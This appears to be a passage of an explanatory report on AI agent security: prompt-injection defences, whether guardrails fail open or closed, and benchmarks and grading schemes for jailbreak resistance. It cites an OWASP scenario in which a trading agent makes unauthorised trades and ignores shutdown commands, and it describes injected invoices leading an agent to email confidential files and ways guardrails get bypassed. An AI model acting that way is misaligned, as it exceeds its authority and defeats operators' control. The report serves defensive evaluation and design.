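| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
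|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% | 29% |
| Bank | 19% | 2% | 4% | 32% | 32% |
| Slack | 58% | 11% | 4% | 48% | 21% |

The two columns for completed tasks come from runs with AgentDojo's ordinary attack.

Without any defence, no attacks on the model succeeded in the office tasks, but more than half did in Slack. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to the office tasks in their sample, which mostly asked the agent to read and summarise. In the bank and in Slack, users asked for actions, and the model was more likely to add another. Because no office attacks succeeded even without a defence, the office results can't be used to measure how well Progent protects an agent.

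Progent's effect on task completion varied just as much. It prevented most attacks in the bank without reducing the number of completed tasks, but in the office it halved that number and had no attacks to prevent. The protected agents also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. The drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a more capable model, but this experiment used only one model. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this kind.

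Some harms remain even if the rules work perfectly. A check on actions won't prevent a planted sentence from making a summary misleading. It is also less effective when the agent's job is to act on what strangers send. The invoice assistant has to take bank details from invoices, and a rule that permits payments to suppliers can't verify that the details on a particular invoice are genuine. Asking a clerk to confirm each payment would help, but clerks who confirm hundreds of payments may stop reading them.

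### Who is responsible for which part?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility and divides it roughly as follows:

- Model developers train models to resist injection, assess the general risks of likely uses and help others to add safeguards.
- Deployers, who offer the agent to its users, isolate it from other systems, limit its permissions, check its inputs and outputs, and monitor what it does.
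- Providers of tools and harnesses supply components that developers and deployers build into their agents.
- Outside services that agents deal with, such as online shops, may be able to check what an agent has authority to do.
- Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access to give it.

According to the brief, models and harnesses can fail in ways that are hard to predict, whereas limits on files, networks and tools can follow fixed rules and determine how much damage a failure does.

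The division of responsibility between model developers and their customers matches what each can change, though developers have an obvious interest in sharing it. Anthropic and OpenAI can't know that an accounts department has given its assistant access to personnel files, and the accounts department can't retrain the model. But a small company may lack the expertise to isolate an agent or judge its permissions, and the brief acknowledges that some users are much better equipped than others to weigh the risks.

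### How far a model's score carries over

A model's score is useful for choosing between models tested in the same way. If attackers succeed 17 times as often against one model as against another in the same scenarios, a company has a good reason to avoid the weaker one. But attacks may succeed much more or less often against a product built on the model than they did against the model in testing.

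A buyer also can't work out a product's attack success rate by combining separate scores for its model and its harness, because only a test of the two together can show it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.5 reduced the rate from 38% to 8% in Skyvern 1.0. The same change raised it from 16% to 25% in Agent-E, where a proportional cut would have brought it below 4%.

Harnesses may affect the attack success rate less as models improve. The newest OpenAI model in those 42 combinations was GPT-5.2, and more recent models may be robust enough to do well in almost any harness, but there is little evidence for this yet. Anthropic's best result for Opus 5, in the browser tests, came with the product's strongest safeguards on, so it partly measures the system around the model.

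Testers have started to look at whole products. Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week public contest with large prizes for indirect injections that work against agent harnesses in commercial use. A buyer would learn more about those products from such a contest than from a model's score, but the results would not cover the permissions each customer sets. For that, the accounts department would need a result for its own deployment or a very similar one.

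## Why does it matter whether a safeguard fails open or fails closed?

A guardrail is software, so it can fail. In the accounts department, the server running the classifier that screens the assistant's outgoing email might crash. The classifier might also take too long, or return an answer that the harness can't interpret. The harness then has to handle the waiting tool call without a decision from the classifier. The safeguard fails open if the harness carries out the call anyway, and fails closed if the harness blocks it.

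Whether a safeguard fails open or closed can determine if a confidential file leaves the company, but it doesn't affect an attack success rate measured while every check is working.

### The principle of fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, makes an early case for failing closed. It lists eight design principles for software that controls access to stored information. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses every request unless someone has explicitly permitted it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

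Their main reason is that people notice some mistakes sooner than others. Suppose the invoice assistant may email only addresses on an approved list. If someone forgets to add a supplier, the clerk's message to that supplier fails, and the clerk complains the same day. Now suppose it may email any address that isn't on a blocklist. If someone forgets to list a dangerous address, mail to it goes through, and nothing in the department's normal work reveals the mistake.

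Strictly, the principle of fail-safe defaults covers how a system should treat requests that nobody anticipated. Failing closed applies the same reasoning to requests that the system failed to check. This is a natural extension, because Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principle to cover a mechanism's inner workings as well as its visible rules. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has since applied it to AI agents in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the Orchideas Framework*, where it becomes a rule of denying by default at the limits of an agent's autonomy.

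### One email, four outcomes

Suppose a planted instruction has led the model to request a tool call that would email a confidential file to a stranger. The harness holds the call while a guardrail checks whether to allow it.

| What the guardrail does | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly denies the email | Blocked | Blocked |
| Wrongly allows the email | Sent | Sent |
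| Does not answer in time | Sent | Blocked |
| Returns an unreadable answer | Sent | Blocked |

Failing closed changes only the last two outcomes. It doesn't stop attacks that a detector misses. When a guardrail wrongly allows the email, it has still answered on time and in the right format, so the harness can't detect the error.

Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows a share *m* of malicious tool calls and gives no usable decision on a share *f*. The share of malicious calls that go through is *m* + *f* if it fails open and *m* if it fails closed. With *m* at 10% and *f* at 1%, that is 11% versus 10%, so a company with a weak detector gains little by failing closed. The gap becomes much larger if an attacker can make the guardrail fail. If it failed on every call, failing open would let every malicious call through, while failing closed would block them all.

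OpenAI's Guardrails, a library that adds checks to applications, fails open by default, according to the November 2025 version of OpenAI's *Quickstart*. When a guardrail can't run, the library returns the same result as when the guardrail runs and finds nothing wrong. OpenAI's example is an invalid model name, so one typo in a settings file could switch off a check on every message while the application kept working normally. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this kind of failure "may go unnoticed in normal use".

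OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode". In the alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", the library raises an error if a guardrail can't run. The names probably come from door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so people can get out. But Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" for a system that refuses access by default, so a buyer told that a guardrail is fail-safe still has to ask whether the tool call goes ahead when the guardrail can't run.

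### Guardrails that answer too late

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a separate toolkit for building agents, can run a guardrail, a check on the user's input, in two modes. In parallel mode, the default, the guardrail and the agent start at the same time. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the guardrail has finished. When a guardrail flags the input, it triggers a "tripwire" and the SDK halts the run with an error.

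In parallel mode, the guardrail may halt the agent too late. Suppose the guardrail needs two seconds, but the model issues a call to send an email after one second and the harness sends it immediately. The guardrail correctly detects the attack, but one second after the email was sent. Failing closed would not have helped, because the guardrail did not fail. A blocking guardrail would have prevented the email, but it would also have added two seconds to every harmless request. OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel mode when a quick response matters more than avoiding wasted work.

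The invoice assistant needs a check on each tool call, because the planted instruction arrives when a tool opens the invoice. Even a blocking guardrail on the user's input would miss the instruction, since it would check only the clerk's harmless request to process the day's invoices.

The prompt injection check in OpenAI's Guardrails library runs before and after each call. By default, the library blocks an offending call but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. Developers can make it halt the run instead. Continuing is more convenient, but the planted instruction may still be in the model's context and could prompt another attempt.

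Some tools bypass these checks. In the JavaScript version of the Agents SDK, tool guardrails cover the tools that developers define themselves. According to OpenAI, they do not cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying changes to files. If the invoice assistant sent email through a shell command, the tool guardrail would never run, so setting it to fail closed would make no difference. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, addresses this gap by requiring a check on every access to every object.

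### What OWASP's verification standard requires

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) from OWASP is a catalogue of 191 requirements that an assessor can test, each assigned to one of three levels. Its ninth chapter covers agents. An April 2026 draft of that chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, has four groups of requirements that bear on failure:

- **Limits.** Each tool has limits on running time, memory, network use and other resources. If a tool exceeds one, the limit fails closed and the tool stops.
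- **Approval.** The software around the model blocks irreversible or privileged actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, until a person has explicitly approved them.
- **Expiry.** An approval applies to one exact action, works only once and expires after a set time. The person sees the full details, such as the recipient and the amount, before deciding.
- **Authorisation.** Ordinary program code or a separate policy engine decides what the agent may access. If the model writes that a user has permission, this has no effect.

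OWASP changed some numbers and wording before it released version 1.0. For example, draft requirement 9.4.4 called for an agent's credentials to rotate on a schedule and after signs of compromise. In version 1.0, requirement C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." OWASP therefore recommends citing requirements with their version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. If a supplier cites only the number, the buyer may look up a different requirement from the one the supplier meant.

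The approval rule fails closed because the payment waits if no approval arrives, whether the clerk is at lunch or the approval system is down. An expiry time also keeps an unused approval from staying valid indefinitely. Suppose a clerk approves a payment at ten in the morning, but a crash prevents it from going out. If the assistant tries to use that approval in the evening with different bank details, the software should reject the attempt both because the approval has expired and because it was for another payment.

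These rules can also help when a detector wrongly allows an attack, whereas failing closed cannot. The email with the confidential file would still need a clerk's approval, and the policy engine might have stopped the assistant from opening the file in the first place.

The draft is less clear about what should happen when a policy check returns no result. It requires the software to block any action that violates a policy, but a crashed policy engine has not found a violation. An assessor might reasonably expect the software to stop the action, while a supplier might reasonably argue that the requirement doesn't cover this case. The approval rule covers irreversible actions, but the company has to decide what happens with other actions.

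### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

In September 2026, OWASP announced that its generative AI project had taken over the Agent Control Standard (ACS), a donated specification that extends the project's guidance to enforcing rules while an agent runs. Version 0.1.0 had been public since 27 May, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* by Pillar Security, a founding contributor.

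OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* relies on hooks, which are points where the harness pauses before an action and sends the details to a separate program called a Guardian Agent. For an email, these details could include the recipient, the attachment, the identity in use and the earlier conversation. The Guardian can permit the action, deny it, modify it, ask a person about it or defer the decision. The rules are meant to be portable, so a company could enforce the same ones on agents built with different frameworks.

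Hooks can also run after a tool has finished. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, which documents a scheme with matching hook names, includes one check before a tool runs and another before the agent processes the result. For the invoice assistant, denying a result at the second check could keep the text of a malicious invoice away from the model, but it could not recall an email that had already been sent.

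In a June 2026 proposal on the standard's public repository, *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations*, bar-capsule (2026) offered programs that connect three agent products to a Guardian. According to bar-capsule, when the Guardian gives no decision, the standard's default is to proceed and write an audit record. A company that wants its agents to fail closed has to choose that option.

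The audit record improves on the default in OpenAI's Guardrails library, where a broken check looks like a clean result. With the record, the accounts department would learn that an email had gone out unchecked, but not in time to stop it.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, now in public preview, is a different scheme with the same initials, and by default it fails closed instead of open. Two suppliers could both truthfully say that their agents support ACS, even though one agent would send the email and the other would block it.

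A program set to fail closed can still fail open. Rock Lambros, one of the leaders of the 2026 Top 10, reviewed bar-capsule's programs and found that the fail-closed option applied when the Guardian was unreachable, but not when it sent an unfamiliar answer. If the verdict was empty or unrecognised, the programs for the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor returned a blank response, which both tools treated as permission to proceed. A typing error or a new kind of verdict in a later version of the standard would have been enough to cause this.

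The contributor corrected the fault within days. A later change switched the programs' default from failing closed to failing open, to match the standard.

Lambros also found that an agent could start a second agent without the Guardian evaluating that step. Reviewers of version 0.1.0 pointed out that the standard required agents to support deferred decisions but did not specify whether an agent should wait, try again or go ahead in the meantime. Until it does, two products that follow the standard could handle the same payment differently.

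### Reasons not to fail closed everywhere

A system that stops working can also be a security failure. Saltzer and Schroeder list three kinds of violation: releasing information, modifying it, and preventing authorised people from using it. An accounts department that can't pay its suppliers has suffered the third kind, whatever the reason.

Small failure rates add up over a long job. Suppose a guardrail fails at random on 1% of tool calls and a batch of invoices takes 20 calls. If the guardrail fails closed, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If it goes down for an hour, it blocks every tool call during that time.

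Bugs in the check can have the same effect. In an early version of one of bar-capsule's programs, two identical calls to the same tool carried the same ID number, so the Guardian rejected the second as a replay (an old message resent by an attacker). An agent could have triggered this just by listing its files twice.

An attacker may also cause a shutdown on purpose. The example Guardian in the same project denies shell commands longer than 8 KiB (roughly 8,000 characters) without scanning them, because a very long command could tie up the scanner. This does little harm if it blocks only one command. But if the invoice assistant stopped all work whenever a check failed, anyone able to send one document that broke the check could hold up every payment. The company can limit the disruption by setting that document aside and processing the rest.

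Another common response is to send undecided actions to a person for approval. But an outage could then produce more requests than clerks will read carefully, and an attacker could cause an outage for that purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder require protection that people can routinely apply correctly. If a tired clerk approves everything, the safeguard has in effect failed open, even though the records show a human approval for every action.

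A safeguard that fails closed can also do harm by stopping a task halfway. Suppose the assistant pays an invoice and then has to mark it as paid. If the check on the second step fails closed, the invoice has been paid but the records still show it as unpaid, and the next run may pay it again. Similarly, Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that suddenly withdrawing someone's access to a file in use could severely disrupt their work.

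It also matters whether the check or the tool timed out. If the check on a payment times out, the payment has not happened yet, so blocking it is simple. If the payment tool times out, the bank may have made the payment without the agent receiving confirmation. In *When Agents Diverge from Reality*, pravitech recommends treating this timeout as an unknown result rather than a failure. The agent should ask the outside system what happened and correct its records before doing anything irreversible.

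The April draft of OWASP's verification standard requires developers to define and test a way to undo reversible actions, and a failure should trigger either that reversal or safe containment. A company can reverse an entry in its own accounts, for example, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file to a stranger.

### Different rules for different actions

Most of these objections apply to failing closed everywhere, but a company can choose separately for each action. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* for AegisAgent, an open-source project, takes this approach. The software denies any action that is high-risk or changes something if it can't confirm that the action is safe, for example because a component is unreachable, an approval has expired, the tool is unknown or the audit log is full. Only low-risk reads may continue when a component fails, and only in cases the guide specifies.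 If the alert system fails, denied actions stay denied.

Under such a policy, the invoice assistant could keep looking up order numbers and drafting replies during an outage, but emails to new addresses and changes to bank details would have to wait. Most of the day's work would continue, and an attacker who broke the check would gain less because the assistant could not take the dangerous actions.

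Deciding which reads are low-risk is difficult. Opening a personnel file changes nothing, but it puts the contents into the model's context, and a later tool call could send them out. Fetching a web page also counts as a read, but the requested address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. If the company lets some reads proceed unchecked, it has to be even more certain that every route by which data can leave the company fails closed.

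The same distinction can guide when a check runs. A parallel check may be adequate while the assistant summarises an invoice, because a late warning can still reach the clerk before anyone acts on the summary. But when the assistant is making a payment, the check has to finish before the payment goes out.

### How developers test what happens on failure

Developers can find out how a safeguard fails by making it fail in a test environment. They can switch off the guardrail's server, delay its answer past the time limit or have it return a verdict that the harness doesn't recognize. They then have the agent request a harmless stand-in for a dangerous action and check whether the tool ran. *Agent guards testing and reference*, documentation from the security vendor Arcjet, lists such failures among the cases to test, along with missing or malformed input. Arcjet advises developers to check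 the side effect as well as the decision, since a call may go through even when the guardrail reports that it was denied.

In one of bar-capsule's tests, the tool only adds one to a counter, and the counter must still be at zero after a denial. The project tests the fail-open and fail-closed settings separately. In another test, the Guardian waits a second before answering, and the test fails if the connecting program responds sooner, because that would mean the program hadn't waited for the decision.

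Lambros's review shows how such tests can mislead. One test passed as soon as any denial error appeared, without confirming that the call had stopped. That test and eleven others did not run unless a particular software package was present, yet the test program still reported OK. Lambros wrote that "green tests on a security control are worse than no tests". The contributor later deliberately added faults to the code, such as letting an action proceed without an audit record, and confirmed that the tests caught them.

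Attack success rates usually don't show whether an agent fails open or fails closed. If every check works throughout a test, *f* is zero, and an agent that fails open gets the same score as an otherwise identical agent that fails closed. If a guardrail breaks during a test, the score can be misleading. An agent that fails closed would block every attack that depends on a checked action and appear highly resistant, but it would block the user's legitimate actions too. A tester would notice this only by also measuring how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

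In computer use, Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 78.6% with safeguards off and 57.1% with them on. If a similar product failed open, the 78.6% figure would be a better guide to its resistance during an outage. A buyer would still need to know how often the safeguards fail and whether an outsider can make them fail.

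## How do published schemes turn test results into grades?

A buyer may not know whether a 21% attack success rate is good. Several organisations therefore convert test results into something easier to interpret, such as a letter, a rank or a price. The best-documented public example comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs the AILuminate family of safety benchmarks.

The AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark tests whether users can get chat systems to produce harmful content, not whether an outsider can hijack an agent. Its grades therefore don't show how the invoice assistant would handle a malicious invoice, but MLCommons has published enough of its method to show how it assigns grades.

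### The resilience gap

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the benchmark. Testers start with 1,200 prompts that invite harmful answers across twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and specialised advice. They send the prompts to the system unchanged, and a language model judges whether each answer is acceptable. A program then rewrites every prompt with each of a set of known jailbreak tactics, such as role play, encoding and translation. The testers send these to the same system, and the same model judges the answers.

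The main result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of acceptable answers without attack − share of acceptable answers under attack

Here is an example with invented numbers. System A gives acceptable answers to 1,080 of the 1,200 original prompts, or 90%. With 20 tactics there are 24,000 rewritten prompts, and it gives acceptable answers to 16,800 of them, or 70%. Its resilience gap is 20 percentage points. System B gives acceptable answers to 60% of the original prompts and 55% of the rewritten ones, so its gap is only 5 points.

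System B has the smaller gap but performs worse both with and without an attack. The gap measures how much the attacks worsen a system's answers, and a system that starts badly has less room to get worse. MLCommons therefore reports the two shares as well as the gap.

### Five grades and a reference system

Each system receives one grade for its answers to the original prompts and another for its answers under attack. Most grade cut-offs depend on a reference system, an open model that performs well and is small enough to run easily. The last column of the table shows the cut-offs from MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

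| Grade | Rule for the share of unacceptable answers | Cut-offs in version 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference system's share | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference system's share | 46.3% and above |

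These cut-offs imply that the reference system gave unacceptable answers about 15.4% of the time. On this scale, the invented System A drops from Good (10% unacceptable) to Fair (30%) under attack. System B, also invented, is Fair both without attacks (40%) and under attack (45%). The two systems get the same security grade, although B gives 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as A under attack.

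Excellent is the only grade with a fixed standard. On 1,200 prompts, a limit of 0.1% allows one unacceptable answer.

### What version 0.5 found

MLCommons published results for 39 text systems in October 2025. Without an attack, three systems earned Very Good and none earned Excellent. Under attack, no system did better than Good. Thirty-five of the 39 systems dropped in grade under attack, 29 by one grade and six by two. The average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a resilience gap of 19.8 points.

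The gap was similar for most hazards. It was largest for hate speech, at 25.7 points, and by far the smallest for sexual content, at 6.4 points. But sexual content also had the lowest share of acceptable answers before any attack, 59%, so its small gap is not evidence of strong performance.

A buyer can't use these results to choose a product because MLCommons withheld the systems' names. It also tested only models with public weights. Its engineers chose them from a popular chatbot ranking and skipped any that failed to run, since they wanted to test as many as possible.

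The automated judge is another weakness. In a check on 921 items, it accepted 17.1% of the unacceptable answers and rejected 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If those error rates applied to every system, a system that never gave a harmful answer under attack would still appear to fail 29.7% of the time and be rated Fair. At least two real systems were rated Good, so the judge's false alarm rate must vary between systems.

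Goel and colleagues argue that the grades are still meaningful because the judge gives stable results and the grading method compensates for noise. Comparing each system with a reference helps because false alarms also raise the reference system's share, but they cancel out only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both systems. MLCommons itself considers the error rates too high for high-stakes decisions.

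### Later versions

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, with named systems and a more accurate judge. In February 2026 it instead released version 0.7, a classification of jailbreak techniques that MLCommons (2026) describes as "not a Benchmark release". MLCommons lists version 0.5, still labelled a draft, as its jailbreak benchmark.

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 0.7 has no comparative results because a judge with reasonable average accuracy may miss almost all attacks of one kind. Without error rates for each kind, a low score could reflect the system's failures or the judge's, and a published comparison might mislead people.

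The new classification covers single messages from a user. By design, it excludes longer conversations and indirect prompt injection through tools or retrieved documents. A version 1.0 built on it would grade chat systems better but would still not cover the invoice assistant.

MLCommons has a separate project for agents. In *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) propose levels from R0 to R5 that an agent reaches one at a time for a particular task. The agent must show that it can do the task (R1) and that it stays within it (R2). At R3 it must protect confidential information, remain under the user's control and cope with unusual circumstances. Resistance to attack comes at R4 because McGregor and colleagues think an agent that lacks the earlier qualities can rarely be secure.

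With this design, a high score in one area can't make up for a failure in another, as it could in an average. An assistant that resisted every injection but often paid the wrong supplier would not reach the security level. The ladder is mostly a plan so far, because its real results, for tasks such as airline booking and managing a vending machine, are evidence only for the lowest level, R0, which means an agent may be capable of the task.

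### Accenture's grades for agents

The consultancy Accenture grades agents from A to D for its catalogue, the Agent Gallery. Accenture's *Security Certification* sets out a grid that combines the likelihood of a security problem with its impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems.

| Impact | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
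| High | C | D | D |
| Medium | B | C | D |
| Low | A | B | C |

When the likelihood is low, an agent gets an A for low impact, a B for medium impact and a C for high impact. The invoice assistant can open confidential files and send email, so an assessor would probably rate its impact as high. Its best possible grade would then be C, however well it resisted attacks. A currency converter with no access to company data could get an A at the same likelihood.

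That makes sense for a company deciding which agents need the most caution. But a C can also mean medium impact with medium likelihood, or low impact with high likelihood. A buyer who wants to know how easily an attacker could succeed has to ask for the separate likelihood rating.

Accenture arrives at the ratings in four steps:

1. It builds the agent's software in an isolated environment.
2. It scans the software for known flaws, and the agent's prompts and tool descriptions for suspicious text, personal data and exposed passwords or keys.
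3. It calls the agent's tools to check that they behave as specified. If a tool requires a login, Accenture skips some of these checks and relies on the scans or on data from the agent's normal operation.
4. It applies a set of rules that turn the findings into ratings for impact and likelihood. For example, a possible prompt injection in a community-made agent that holds an access key raises both.

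The scan for prompt injection uses a classifier that was 94.8% accurate on its test set, but it looks for malicious instructions already in the agent's own prompts or tool descriptions. That helps against a supplier who ships a malicious tool, but an agent with clean components could still obey a malicious instruction in an invoice. None of the four steps involves sending the agent injected documents and counting how many attacks succeed.

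A grade may also have nothing to do with prompt injection. In one of Accenture's examples, a server received a B because of a serious known software flaw that nobody had patched.

### OWASP's score for weaknesses

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates the severity of a weakness in an agent, so a higher score is worse. It does not measure how many attacks the agent resists.

AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The CVSS base score depends on how difficult a flaw is to exploit and how much harm exploiting it would do. OWASP's "force multiplier" concept is that the same flaw can be more dangerous in an agent, because agents run continuously, pursue goals over time, and act on tools and other agents.

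Version 0.8 of AIVSS has these ingredients:

- **The base score.** The assessor rates the weakness under CVSS version 4.0.
- **The agentic score.** The assessor rates the agent on ten "risk amplification factors". These ratings and a threat multiplier produce the Agentic AI Risk Score.
- **The mitigation factor.** This enters the final equation along with the other two scores. The result falls into a severity band.

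The agentic score is meant for dangers like the one in an OWASP scenario where a financial trading agent misinterprets a prompt and starts making unauthorised, high-risk trades. The agent ignores commands to shut down, and staff have to disconnect it from the network by hand because it has no independent kill switch.

OWASP cautions that the ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. Moving from the lowest level to the middle one may add much less danger than moving from the middle to the highest, but calculating with the ratings assumes that equal steps add equal risk. A small difference between two AIVSS scores therefore means little.

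OWASP also applies AIVSS to ten core risks for agents, listed from most to least severe in experts' judgment. Tool misuse comes first, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions comes last. Prompt injection is a bigger problem than that last place implies, because OWASP's entry for tool misuse includes several attacks that depend on it, such as one in which an injection makes an agent use its own legitimate system tools to destroy data.

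A severity score helps a company decide what to fix first. Suppose testers find that the invoice assistant can email strangers without approval and sometimes reveals the names of its tools. AIVSS offers a consistent way to rank these weaknesses, but the ranking would not show how often an injected invoice succeeds in exploiting either one.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has proposed a similar scheme for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the forum's CVSS-style system rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. This scheme grades the attack, whereas AILuminate grades the system under attack.

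### Cisco's leaderboard

Leaderboards rank models instead of giving them letter grades. Cisco, which sells network and security products, including one for protecting AI applications, publishes a leaderboard of attack success rates. A companion report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), compares 15 closed models from five developers. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single-message attacks and also ran 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over a conversation.

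The two methods gave different rankings. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate for single messages, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest for conversations, at 7.9%. The table shows three models that did worse in conversations.

| Model | Single-message attacks that succeeded | Conversation attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
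| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

The first column alone makes Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look practically equal. By contrast, all three Amazon models did better in conversations. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of conversation attacks by 45 percentage points. A leaderboard entry that gave only the model's name would not show this difference.

Small differences in rank deserve little weight. Each model faced an average of about 466 conversation attacks, so chance could explain the 3.3-point gap between Nova 2 Lite and Opus 4.5.

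Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a product would add. Their tests also covered a wide range of content, and the models' weakest areas included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. An average that includes these areas is of limited use to an accounts department worried about stolen files.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ranks models by the estimated cost of breaking their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four models by asking them for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components and used software to recombine them into several hundred thousand test prompts.

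The aim was to find a "universal jailbreak", which FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated cost is what an attacker using FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find one. For example, if each candidate cost $1 to test and one in 58 was universal, the expected cost would be $58.

That was the figure for xAI's Grok 4.5 across all the domains, and it was $24 in the cyber domain alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one in this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

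A price has an advantage over a success rate because it accounts for the attacker's effort. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts is still a serious problem if a thousand attempts cost $5. A price is also easy to interpret for a company that can guess how much an attacker would spend.

FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its own software, starting with a low-effort attacker. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The price also covers only the search, so an attacker who uses a universal jailbreak that someone else has posted online may pay almost nothing.

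Like AILuminate, this leaderboard measures misuse by the person typing, not the hijacking of agents.

### Other leaderboards, and who publishes them

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 54 models by the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical or biological weapons works in one attempt. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

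PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* comes closest to the accounts department's concerns. It tests models as agents on business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, while an attacker tries to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate systems.

Some of these publishers have a commercial interest in the results. Cisco, Gray Swan and PromptArmor all sell security products or services, and alarming numbers may help them find customers. Gray Swan also tests models for the developers it ranks. FAR.AI has no product to protect, but it promotes its own Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it suggests governments could require when they buy AI. These interests are a reason to check how each publisher chose its attacks, though they don't make the figures wrong. Checking is difficult because most publishers keep at least some of their attacks secret.

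### How the same answers can earn different grades

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chat system faces 20 jailbreak tactics. Two of them get unacceptable answers 80% of the time, and the other 18 get them 10% of the time. The table applies AILuminate's cut-offs to these results under different testing decisions.

| Decision | Share of unacceptable answers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Average all 20 tactics | 17% | Good |
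| Leave out ten of the weaker tactics | 24% | Fair |
| Count only the most effective tactic | 80% | Poor |
| Average all 20, but use a reference system with a share of 8% instead of 15.4% | 17% | Fair |

The system's answers are the same in every row.

The choice of attacks explains the difference between the first two rows. AILuminate gives every tactic equal weight, but Goel and colleagues found that a few tactics caused most of the damage and the least effective had almost no effect. Adding weak tactics therefore improves a grade. Maple and colleagues point out that it is hard to know whether a system has become more robust or has faced easier attacks when the set of attacks changes between versions.

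The third row is closer to the position of an attacker, who can keep using whatever works. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their grade does not assess risk because an attacker needs to succeed only once. An average is better for tracking whether a developer's defences are improving overall. FAR.AI's measure is nearer to a worst case, because one universal jailbreak is enough to set the price.

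The number of attempts can change a grade in the same way. Gray Swan's figures are success rates for a single attempt, and the results for Opus 4.5 showed that such a rate does not determine the rate for a hundred attempts.

Cut-offs hide differences within a grade and exaggerate differences at its edges. Under AILuminate's rules, systems that fail 24% and 46% of the time are both Fair, but one that fails 23% of the time is Good. Similarly, an attack that works on 74% of requests falls below FAR.AI's threshold for a universal attack, although an attacker might still find it very useful.

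A relative grade also depends on other systems. MLCommons describes Good as a competitive level of safety given the current state of the art. If models improve and MLCommons chooses a better reference system, an unchanged product could drop from Good to Fair. A buyer comparing this year's grade with last year's would need to know which reference system MLCommons used each time.

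## How do schemes based on required controls assign levels, and who checks them?

A company can also rate an agent by checking which defences it has, without attacking it. An assessor checks the agent against a list of required controls, such as a filter on incoming documents or a clerk's approval for payments, and the agent earns a level or a certificate if they are in place. OWASP publishes one such list, which anyone can use for free. A company that sells insurance for AI agents publishes another, AIUC-1, which leads to a certificate.

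### Three levels of assurance

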